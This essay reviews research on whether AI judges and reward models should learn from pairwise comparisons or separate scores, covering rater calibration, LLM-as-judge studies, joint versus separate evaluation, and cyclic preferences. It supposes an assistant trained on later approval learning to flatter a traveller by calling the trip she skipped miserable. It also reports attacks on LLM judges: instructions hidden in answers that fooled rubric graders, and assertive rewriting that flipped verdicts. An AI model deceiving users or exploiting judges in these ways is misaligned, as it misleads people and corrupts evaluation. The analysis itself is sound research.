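Suppose Lisbon is better than Vienna. Anna is generous and would give Lisbon 0.9 and Vienna 0.8, while Ben is harsh and would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If Anna scores Lisbon and Ben scores Vienna, the gap is 0.7 and the rule picks Lisbon 85% of the time. If they swap, Vienna leads by 0.5 and the rule picks Lisbon 25% of the time. The coin toss makes these cases equally likely, so the rule picks Lisbon 55% of the time overall.

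The proof works the same way for any two raters. If A is the better item, the rule chooses it with probability (1 + A's score - B's score)/2, whichever score is higher. Averaging over the coin toss gives

1/2 + [(Anna's A - Anna's B) + (Ben's A - Ben's B)]/4

Each bracket contains only one person's scores, so Anna's generosity and Ben's harshness cancel out. Both differences are positive because each rater would score the better item higher, so the total is always more than one half. Wang and Shah extend the idea to larger problems, including ranking many items.

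The advantage can be tiny. If Anna and Ben each separated the trips by only 0.01, the rule would be right 50.5% of the time. The theorem also assumes that raters never put two items in the wrong order, so it doesn't cover the random errors that Shah and colleagues measured. It applies to cases where nobody has seen both items. If Anna saw both trips, her order alone would identify the better one every time under the same assumptions. The result therefore gives developers a reason to keep the numbers when they must divide a large pool of items among many raters, but an assistant choosing among three trips can show the traveller all of them.

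## Whether the advantage holds when machines learn or make the judgements

When a planner relies on a comparator, the consistency of people's answers matters, but so does the kind of answer, because a network may learn more from one kind than from another. The first two tests of this gave opposite results.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game-playing programs on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. A network learned from these choices to assign a reward to each moment of a clip, and the robots and programs learned to maximize this reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice, and 700 choices were enough for the robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true rewards.

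The researchers asked for choices because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But in their experiment on the two formats, a program that knew the true rewards answered in place of people. In one version, it named the clip with the higher total reward. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total, and the network learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error.

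The exact totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more, yet comparisons worked much better for the robots. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose most clips are worth between 1 and 3 points and a few are worth 100. Predicting 90 for a 100-point clip adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the values of a 1-point clip and a 3-point clip adds only 8. Training therefore concentrates on the 100-point clips, even though the network already ranks them above the rest. A network trained on comparisons gets almost no penalty for a pair like 90 against 3, so it learns mostly from the close pairs.

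For the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, and the two formats gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. So the robot experiment is good evidence against fitting squared errors to scores of very unequal size, and weaker evidence against scores in general. It provides no evidence about human judges, because the program never made a mistake.

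### Eight hundred translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this with people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, using 400 German sentences, each translated into English by two different systems. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen compared the two translations of each sentence and could answer "no preference".

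The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 - (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and answers unrelated to the translations give about 0. Some translations and pairs appeared twice, so the researchers could also check whether people agreed with their own earlier answers.

| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
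| Agreement between people | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answer | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Agreement between the most consistent people | not given | 0.506 (8 people) | 0.391 (5 people) |

People who compared translations were somewhat more consistent with themselves than people who rated them, though with so few people a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found their task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for rating. But they agreed with each other no more than the raters did. Many pairs were hard to separate because the two translations were similar or similarly bad, and people who are each consistent can still disagree about such pairs.

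Standardising means subtracting a person's average rating from each of her ratings and dividing the result by their standard deviation. Suppose Anna rates Lisbon, Vienna and the cottage 5, 4 and 3, Ben rates them 3, 2 and 1, and Clara rates them 5, 3 and 1. Anna's worst trip has the same rating as Ben's best, so the three seem to disagree badly. Their averages are 4, 2 and 3, and their standard deviations are 1, 1 and 2. After standardising, all three have ratings of 1, 0 and -1. This works as long as everyone rates a similar mix of items. If Ben had rated only bad trips, standardising would wrongly adjust his low ratings as if he were a harsh rater.

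Choices between pairs can't be standardised in this way because a choice has no average or spread. Anna, Ben and Clara would all choose Lisbon over Vienna and Vienna over the cottage, so their choices never had the faults that standardising corrects. People can still disagree about what matters, for instance when one reader minds a wrong word and another minds a clumsy sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that such differences can do more damage in comparisons because they can't be normalised, but standardising doesn't remove them from ratings either. The differences in the first row of the table are also small. Only the improvement from standardising was statistically significant, and the researchers calculated alpha on different scales for ratings and choices.

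They then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and had each score 1,314 new translations. They checked these scores against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference translation. The rank correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.219 for the model trained on ratings and 0.131 for the one trained on comparisons. When they used the reward models to improve a translation system, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

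The advantage of ratings must come mainly from what the answers contain or how the models learn from them, rather than from the ratings' higher agreement, which Kreutzer and colleagues credit. They also ran the experiment with simulated feedback, calculated from the reference translations, and the advantage was larger without people. The correlations were 0.257 for ratings and 0.131 for comparisons. With human feedback, the correlation was about 0.04 lower for ratings and no lower for comparisons.

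Part of the gap in correlation may come from the test, which ranks translations of different sentences against each other. A difficult sentence tends to need many edits whichever system translates it. A model can learn this from ratings but not from comparisons between two translations of the same sentence, because the difficulty is a context offset of the kind that Lee and colleagues later analysed. Learning it raises the correlation, but a planner choosing between translations of one sentence doesn't need it. The BLEU scores come closer to measuring what a planner does need, and they differed by only 0.3 points.

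### When the judge is a language model

Developers now often replace human judges with language models. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) used two such judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, to study replies to people's personal problems. They described a reply's approach along two dimensions: whether it soothes or challenges the person, and how far it helps her see her situation realistically and make her own choice. They wanted to know which of six model-written replies to each of 300 problems came closest to a human adviser's approach.

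In one method, the judges scored every reply separately on both dimensions, and the researchers calculated how far each reply's scores were from those of the human reply. In the other, the judges read each reply next to the human one and estimated how much the two differed, once in each order. The two judges agreed on which of two replies was closer to the human one 74.6% of the time with separate scores and 87.7% with direct comparisons. The correlation between their assessments of replies to the same problem rose from 0.36 to 0.71.

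The judges compared each candidate reply with the same human reply, which produced a score for each candidate, and never saw two candidates side by side. The question also favoured comparison because it asked how close one text was to another. Answering it with separate scores requires scoring both texts and subtracting.

Two models could agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement with people matters more. Comparisons matched the majority view of human raters 73% of the time, while separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time. That improvement of 4 to 10 percentage points is smaller than the 13-point gain in agreement between the model judges.

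For overall quality, the correlation between judges' separate scores was 0.59 when the replies came from one model and 0.78 when they came from different models, both higher than the 0.36 for separate scores of approach. These figures show that the format matters less when judges find a property easy to score, but they don't show that scoring quality is more reliable than comparing it.

Kumar and colleagues also used each method to train a model, with the same algorithm and number of training steps. Replies matched the intended approach 23.6% of the time before training, 30.1% after training on separate scores and 32.2% after training on comparisons. The figures after training are averages of three runs, which varied by about 1.5 points, so the 2-point difference could be noise. Training on comparisons also produced a larger gain in truthfulness and accountability, 0.50 points against 0.31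 on a seven-point scale, a gap well outside the variation between runs. However, all these figures come from model judges, one of which also provided the training feedback.

### Confident answers and tied scores

The strongest case against comparison comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had four language models judge pairs of answers to ordinary requests, then rewrote the losing answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing their facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the models compared the two answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

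A coarse scale could produce that result because it misses small changes. A score from 1 to 7 may stay the same when an answer becomes more confident, but also when the answer becomes slightly better. For an open-ended question, some readers might also reasonably prefer the more confident version.

Tripathi and colleagues partly answer these objections with a second test, in which a program could check which answer was better. Each request had three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. The researchers paired an answer that followed all three with one that broke some of them, and rewrote the worse one to sound assertive. After this change, judges that compared the answers made many more mistakes, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions. Judges that scored the answers separately stayed about as accurate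 as before, so their scores were sensitive enough to reflect a broken instruction without being swayed by the tone.

When both answers followed all the instructions, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the same answers, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties. They usually picked the answer with the more striking style.

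A planner making a single choice can safely pick the more assertive of two equally good options, because either will do. But in training, thousands of such choices do harm by teaching a model to sound assertive. In their last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used a language model to make three low-ranked models' answers more assertive. The three models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

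Scoring can also be manipulated, and neither scoring nor comparison is safer against every kind of attack. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on automated grading, reports that instructions hidden in an answer fooled graders using a marking scheme in 56.9% of attacks on average. It also cites work in which comparison was more resistant than scoring to phrases that raise the score of any answer containing them.

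Order can also affect both comparisons and scores for single answers. Language models often favour the first or the second answer they read, and Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their tests partly because this bias was so strong. Asking in both orders corrects for this but doubles the number of judgements. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges scoring a single answer favour scores at particular positions in the list of possible scores. If the prompt covers several criteria, their order changes the scores too. A few random reorderings were enough to reduce the error for most models.

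### Agreement with human choices

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how often four language models picked the answer people preferred. The models scored each answer alone, chose between two answers, or, in a mixed format, read both answers and scored each. The table gives accuracy for the best variant of each format on two collections of human preferences, first RewardBench and then MT-Bench.

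| Judge | Each answer scored alone | Both read, each scored | Both read, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0%, 83.6% | 87.6%, 86.8% | 90.5%, 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3%, 81.5% | 76.8%, 82.6% | 74.2%, 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1%, 74.0% | 71.0%, 80.4% | 63.9%, 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2%, 81.6% | 71.0%, 80.9% | 69.7%, 75.4% |

GPT-4o, by far the strongest of the four models, did best when it chose between the answers, while the three small models did worst that way. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer, and that scoring each answer gives a weak judge an intermediate step. Results from the mixed format, in which the judge sees both answers but scores each one, show that seeing two options together and having to choose between them have separate effects. On MT-Bench, Mistral gained 6 points from seeing both answers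 and lost 7 when it had to pick one instead of scoring them.

The MT-Bench figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which human judges were unanimous, so they provide little evidence about close calls. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and much stronger judges now exist. If comparison helps because a judge is capable, those judges should benefit at least as much. Some evidence from law supports this. According to the review of legal grading, practising attorneys in *JudgmentBench* (2026) judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. Their comparisons put the levels in almost perfect order, while their scores from a marking scheme barely did so. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers. But on American law exams, a judge that used the marking scheme to compare answers with each other did no better than one that used it to score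 them.

The accuracy of a model's scores also depends on how developers read them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and many developers keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives Lisbon a 20% chance of a 6, a 45% chance of a 7 and a 35% chance of an 8, and gives Vienna 35%, 45% and 20% for the same scores. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 7.15 for Lisbon and 6.85 for Vienna. Llama's most likely scores on a nine-point scale were tied for 35% of the pairs in RewardBench. Switching to the average raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, a bigger change than most of the differences between formats in the table.

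Some of the more dramatic results in favour of comparison may be largely due to this. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites Shibata and Miyamura's study of essay marking, which measured a Llama model's agreement with human marks on a scale where 0 means chance. The model's agreement was 0.633 when it compared essays and 0.021 when it scored them in the simplest way. That measure requires the marks themselves to match, so a judge that orders essays sensibly but gives nearly all of them a 4 will do badly on it. Such a judge would still be of some use to a planner.

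### Which tasks suit which format

Scoring suits requirements that the judge can check by looking at one option, such as whether a trip costs less than 800 euros, leaves after the twelfth and avoids overnight trains. A judge who compares trips instead is more likely to overlook a failed requirement when the brochure is well written. Scoring is also better when many options are equally good, when the judge is a small model, or when different people rate different parts of a large pool and their ratings can be standardised.

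Comparison suits differences that are real but hard to put on a scale, such as which of two itineraries is more coherent. The judge must be able to consider both options at once. Comparison also makes sense when values vary enormously in size, as they did for the robots, or when the question is how close something is to an example.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among k answers takes k(k - 1)/2 judgements, while scoring them takes k. Four answers need 6 comparisons or 4 scores, and eight need 28 or 8. A planner that only needs to find the best of eight trips can do so with 7 comparisons, or 14 if it compares each pair in both orders, provided the preferences contain no cycles.

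Most decisions involve both kinds of question, and an assistant can use a different format for each. It can score each trip against the traveller's requirements, drop the trips that fail, and compare the rest. This would have protected the judges in the formatting test by removing the assertive answer with the missing paragraph before the comparison.

### Separating the answers from the training

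None of these studies shows whether comparisons help because people or models answer them better, or because the usual way of training on them works better. Christiano and colleagues changed the answers and the *loss* (the penalty that training reduces) at the same time, as did Kreutzer and colleagues. But a developer can combine any kind of answer with either loss. *Pair2Score* (2026), for example, first trains a model on comparisons of essays and then turns it into one that gives marks.

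An experiment could therefore cross three ways of asking with two ways of training:

| What judges do | Train on levels (squared error) | Train on pairs (logistic loss) |
|---|---|---|
| See one option and score it | Use the scores | Turn the scores into choices |
| See two options and score each | Use the scores | Turn the scores into choices |
| See two options and choose one | Fit a score to each option, then use those | Use the choices |

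The experiment can use the same controls as the simpler test proposed earlier and the same outcome, the value lost when choosing from new lists. Researchers should also standardise each judge's scores and rescale extreme values before training, so that scoring isn't marked down for faults that simple arithmetic can fix. In the bottom left cell, the comparisons have to link all the options within a situation, and the fitted scores will have an arbitrary zero in each situation. Subtracting each situation's average from its scores in every cell of that column would therefore be fairest.

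To measure the lost value, researchers need options whose true values they know without relying on either format. Knox and colleagues' delivery game would work because its dollar values are known.

If the middle row does better than the top one under both losses, judges benefit from seeing options together. If the bottom row does better than the middle one, they also benefit from answering with a choice. If the right-hand column does better in every row, the benefit comes from the loss, and developers could keep collecting scores and turn them into pairs afterwards. With error-free simulated answers, the pairwise method did better for robots and worse for translations. The difference between the columns will therefore probably depend on the task, so the researchers should run the experiment on several tasks.

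## Whether the option people prefer is the one that serves them

A week in Lisbon has no known value to check a choice against, unlike a route in Knox and colleagues' delivery game. If the traveller consistently picks the wrong trip, a comparator that predicts her perfectly will pick it too. She might pick wrongly because she compares several trips when choosing but goes on only one, and people judge things differently when they have nothing to compare them with.

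### Seen together and seen alone

In *joint evaluation*, a person judges options side by side, while in *separate evaluation* she judges each without seeing the others. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) treats these as the ends of a continuum, with cases in between such as someone who views houses one at a time but still remembers the previous one. People can give scores or prices in either mode.

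Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered more. The evidence for this second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing both and seeing only one was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

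Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects how much they offer to pay, but they all know that a torn cover is bad. When they compare the two dictionaries side by side, they can easily see that one has twice as many entries.

He found similar reversals with job candidates and CD players. The candidates differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in an obscure computer language. The CD players differed in how many discs they held and in their distortion, a measure of sound quality that few students could interpret. The table gives the average salary or price that students offered.

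| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player: 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player: 0.01% distortion, 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| First CD player, with the range of distortion given | $222 | $222 |
| Second CD player, with the range of distortion given | $186 | $177 |

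In the last two rows, Hsee told students that distortion in most CD players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal disappeared, so students who saw one player had mainly lacked a sense of scale. Either a second option or a sentence stating the range can provide that. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues had students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on her score on an invented exam. Without further information, students rated her 5.1 if she scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she scored 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

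Some of the advantage of comparing over scoring may therefore come from asking people to score things without telling them what is normal. Before asking the traveller to score a hotel, the assistant can tell her what hotels in Lisbon usually cost and how far they usually are from the centre.

### Differences she won't notice later

Joint evaluation can also make people care too much about a difference. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options overestimate how much differences of degree will affect their happiness, because they see the options side by side but will experience only one. They call this error *distinction bias*.

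In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and predicted their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who considered several outcomes together predicted 3.3 for selling 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who considered only one outcome predicted 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9. Both groups predicted low happiness for selling no copies, at 1.7 and 2.2. The bias therefore affected differences between good outcomes but not the difference between good and bad. It also disappeared when a professor's grade replaced the number of sales, because students already know how they would feel about a grade such as a B.

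In a further experiment, some students at a Chinese university made a real choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the bigger chocolate. The researchers assigned other students to one option without mentioning the alternative, and asked how they felt on a scale from -4 to 4. The average was 2.4 for the success and -0.7 for the failure. Choosers had expected the bigger chocolate to bring much more pleasure, but students enjoyed the two sizes about equally.

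A majority and an average can disagree without anyone choosing badly, as they did for the ten friends and Lisbon's hills, but that is unlikely to explain this result. If 65% of students were at least as happy with the failure, the other 35% would have to prefer the success by an average of about 9 points to produce the overall average gap of 3.1, and the scale is only 8 points wide.

In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed, although the poetry result held up. Nobody in the poetry experiment sold a book, so it is better evidence about how people imagine their feelings than about how they feel.

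Distinction bias complicates Christiano's argument that comparison picks up small improvements that scores miss. A traveller benefits from spending an hour less at the airport even if she never hears about the longer wait. But if she compares two hotel rooms, she may pay for an extra four square metres that she would never have missed.

Hsee and Zhang advise people to compare options the way they will experience the result, either one at a time or side by side. Someone buying loudspeakers should listen to one pair, write down an impression, take a break and then listen to the other pair in a different room. Someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses side by side, because the other guests will compare them too.

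### What a comparison can reveal

A defender of comparison can reply that separate evaluation causes worse mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. They also valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options side by side. The buyer of the larger dinnerware set can throw away the broken pieces and still have seven extra, so the side-by-side preference is clearly right in that case.

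In the dictionary experiment, comparison also serves the buyer better if she wants to look things up, because a missing entry will bother her more than a torn cover. Hsee and Zhang accept that comparison is often better when the aim is something other than enjoyment, such as admitting the most able students to a university. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the reversals alone don't show which mode of evaluation is reliable.

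A useful test is whether a difference would affect the traveller even if she never knew about the other option. Two insurance policies, one covering €20,000 of hospital bills and the other €200,000, will feel the same to her unless she breaks a leg. A comparison rightly draws her attention to that difference, but it may draw just as much attention to the four square metres. The assistant could therefore use a comparison to find the differences between two options, then estimate how much each difference would matter to someone who had only one of the options.

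### Plans that only look helpful

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the plans people prefer are the ones that help them. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for answering each of 300 questions, half of them multi-step maths problems and half trivia that required several facts. In 5,584 comparisons, 126 users picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or declared a tie. Each user then received one of the two plans at random, regardless of her choice, and had three minutes to answer the question with a calculator or web search.

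This produced 4,388 attempts. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each user's skill and each plan's difficulty from accuracy and speed. They called the easier plan in each pair the more helpful one. The table shows how often each method picked that plan, with ties counted as half.

| Method of picking a plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
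| The plan GPT-4o preferred when judging for users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan with the higher score from a reward model (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

With 150 questions of each kind, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so users' preferences weren't clearly better than a coin toss at identifying the more helpful plan. The reward models were mostly better at predicting which plan users would prefer than which would help them more. One of them, Skywork, matched users' preferences about two thirds of the time on both kinds of question, but picked the more helpful plan only 51% of the time in maths and 53% in trivia. Training a planner to satisfy such a model would mostly teach it to write plans that look good to users.

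In 129 cases, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some of these plans had flaws that appeared only when people used them. One trivia plan told users to run a single search for the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated, which took a user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and these worked. Familiarity also misled people. For a question about a basketball player's average, most users preferred the plan that added up her points for the whole season and then divided by the number of games. Only 30% of those who received that plan got the answer right, while everyone who worked it out per game did. Users also preferred shorter plans, much as the model judges discussed earlier favored assertive answers.

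The study probably understates how much users knew. Each plan's helpfulness was estimated from only eight or nine attempts, so some of the plans labelled more helpful probably weren't. If the labels were right three times in four, someone who always picked the better plan would match them only 75% of the time. Users' scores of 52.0% and 55.7% would then mean that they picked the better plan about 54% and 61% of the time, which is still poor.

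In some pairs, the two plans may also have been about equally good. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plans produced clearly better results than the worse ones, but they had sorted the plans by those results, so chance alone would produce a gap. Two identical plans that each work 70% of the time would differ by about 17 percentage points on average after nine attempts each. Users received plans at random, so the researchers could also compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the one they had rejected. This comparison avoids the sorting problem, and the two groups were about equally fast and accurate. So users were not good at picking plans even for themselves, and the problem was not just that they disagreed with each other.

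These results are evidence against judging plans by looking at them, but they don't show that comparing is worse than scoring, because no user scored a plan on its own. The reward models did score plans separately, but most had learned from people's preferences. The tasks were also short and had correct answers, unlike choosing a holiday. Someone choosing a holiday knows better than anyone else what she wants from it, but she also has to foresee much more.

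### The choice now and the verdict afterwards

"Human preferences" can mean the choice a person makes now or the result she would endorse afterwards. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues drew a similar distinction between *decision utility*, which guides choices, and *experienced utility*, which is how the results feel. But how a result feels is only part of whether a person endorses it. The traveller might have a dull week with her sister in Vienna and still be glad she went.

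If the goal is to predict the choice a person makes now, comparison measures the right thing. A plan that users prefer satisfies their preferences in this sense even if it slows them down, so Balepur and colleagues' findings are no objection. A developer still has to decide whether to use judgments of options seen together or seen alone, since a student who prefers the bigger dictionary when she sees both may offer less for it than for the smaller one when she sees each alone. Judging options together is the natural choice for a planner with a list of candidates.

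If the goal is the result she would endorse afterwards, a comparison made beforehand is only a forecast, and the evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts is discouraging. This goal also limits the feedback the assistant can collect. After a week in Lisbon, she can't compare it with the week in Vienna she never had. She can only rate Lisbon or say whether she would go again. Feedback on one-off decisions therefore tends to consist of absolute judgements, which are affected by the moods and personal standards that comparisons are supposed to remove. This supports the critics who say that a planner needs more than comparisons, though they usually argue from what a planner must decide and seldom from what people can report.

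Later endorsement is also a flawed standard. In the chocolate experiment, students who chose the failure and the bigger chocolate rated it 0.1 on average, compared with -0.7 among those who had no choice. Hsee and Zhang suggest that people may come to like what they have chosen, although the choosers may have been fonder of chocolate to begin with. Bad weather can also make a sensible booking look foolish. An assistant trained to win approval afterwards could even learn to make her feel better about her booking by telling her that Vienna was miserable that week.

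Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for what helps people risks paternalism. If the traveller hears that most people regretted the night train and still wants to take it, the assistant should book it. Knowing what people endorse afterwards is most useful for informing her choice, and using that knowledge to overrule her is much harder to justify.

### Following people up

To find out whether comparisons predict later endorsement, researchers need to question the same people before and after real decisions. They could start with choices people can repeat, such as lunches, routes to work or plans for routine tasks. Before trying two options, half the participants would compare them, and the other half would score each in a separate sitting, with information about what is normal. Everyone would then try both options in random order. A day later and again a month later, they would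 say which one they would want an assistant to choose next time.

Holidays need a different design because few people can take both trips. Participants could agree to accept either of two trips, and the researchers could assign one at random and ask for a rating afterwards. If people took the trip they preferred, the researchers couldn't tell whether a high rating reflected the trip or the kind of person who picks it. They could also tell only half the participants which trip they had missed, to learn how much the rating depends on knowing about the alternative.

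Such a study would need about 1,500 decisions per method to distinguish a method that predicts endorsement 60% of the time from one that predicts it 55% of the time, even if people's later answers contained no errors. If comparisons predicted endorsement better than scores, developers could keep collecting comparisons whichever meaning of "preferences" they had in mind. If scores did better, but only when the options differed by degree, distinction bias would be the likely cause, and the remedy for those choices would be to have people evaluate each option separately. If neither did much better than chance, and users' preferences barely beat chance in the plan study, developers would have to train planners on how people's choices turned out.

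## What to do when comparisons form cycles

An assistant that scores each trip can always choose the one with the highest score, but one that only compares trips may have no option that beats all the others. Suppose a comparator predicts that Lisbon beats Vienna 90% of the time, Vienna beats the cottage 70% of the time, and the cottage beats Lisbon 60% of the time. Whichever trip the assistant books, another beats it. How much such cycles weaken the case for comparison depends on how often they occur and whether there is a sensible way to choose when they do.

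### How one person's choices form a cycle

Suppose the traveller's rule is to take the cheaper of two trips if it saves her more than €100, and otherwise to take the sunnier one. Lisbon is the sunniest and costs €700, Vienna comes next at €620, and the cottage is the least sunny at €540. She picks Lisbon over Vienna and Vienna over the cottage, because in each case the cheaper trip would save her only €80. But the cottage is €160 cheaper than Lisbon, so she picks the cottage over Lisbon. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid fretting about small sums, and she has followed it every time.

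In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to try to elicit this kind of switching between features. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the sequence and the better odds when they were far apart.

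Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a screening session. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed at least one cycle. One student picked each gamble over the next 75% to 85% of the time, but picked the first over the last only 15% of the time. Another said he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the odds when they weren't. When the experimenter asked whether this could make his choices circular, he said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

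In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants, again after screening. About 31% of the groups of three applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people who had consistent preferences but sometimes wavered. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and a few firmly denied making any and asked to see the record.

These experiments show that researchers can produce cycles, but not that cycles are common. Tversky had picked both the participants and the gambles to produce them. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 made circular choices with the original gambles, but only six did when the gaps in probability were twice as large. Birnbaum (2010) later found that few people's choices between gambles fitted this kind of switching rule.

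Tversky's theory is more troubling for comparison than his data. Someone who judges trips one at a time has to combine everything about each trip into an overall impression, and fixed overall impressions can't form a cycle. Someone who sees two trips together can instead go through them feature by feature, which is easier because she only has to compare sun with sun and sea with sea. Tversky proved that with three or more features this method is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the traveller rates the trips like this:

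| | Sun | Sea | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Vienna | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cottage | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If differences counted in proportion to their size, all three trips would tie. But suppose a 1-point difference counts as 1 and a 2-point difference as only 1.4. Lisbon then beats Vienna, because its 1-point leads on sun and sea add up to 2, while its 2-point deficit on company counts as only 1.4. Vienna beats the cottage in the same way, and the cottage beats Lisbon. The shortcut that makes comparing easier than scoring is enough to produce this cycle, even though she hasn't ignored anything.

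### Groups and people who change their minds

A group can have cyclical preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one friend ranks Lisbon first, then Vienna, then the cottage. A second ranks Vienna first, then the cottage, then Lisbon, and a third ranks the cottage first, then Lisbon, then Vienna. Two of the three prefer Lisbon to Vienna, two prefer Vienna to the cottage, and two prefer the cottage to Lisbon. A comparator trained on their pooled answers would learn this cycle, with each trip winning 67% of the time against the next.

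The same thing can happen to one person over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic who teaches in three buildings during the week and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. On any given day she ranks the places by distance, and that ranking can't be circular. A cycle in someone's average choices therefore doesn't show that they ever had cyclical preferences.

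There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain. If someone's ranking is consistent at every moment, her choice frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) - P(A over C) ≤ 1

If a person whose rankings are always consistent ranks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, she must do both at least 80% of the time, and so must rank A over C at least that often. In general, the rate of A over B plus the rate of B over C, minus the rate of A over C, cannot exceed 1. For the three trips, the result is 0.9 + 0.7 - 0.4 = 1.2, so the figures could not have come from a group of people with consistent rankings, or from one person who switches between consistent rankings. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, but the answers agree with an average of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. Therefore at least one in five people, or one person at least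 a fifth of the time, must prefer Lisbon to Vienna, Vienna to the cottage and the cottage to Lisbon.

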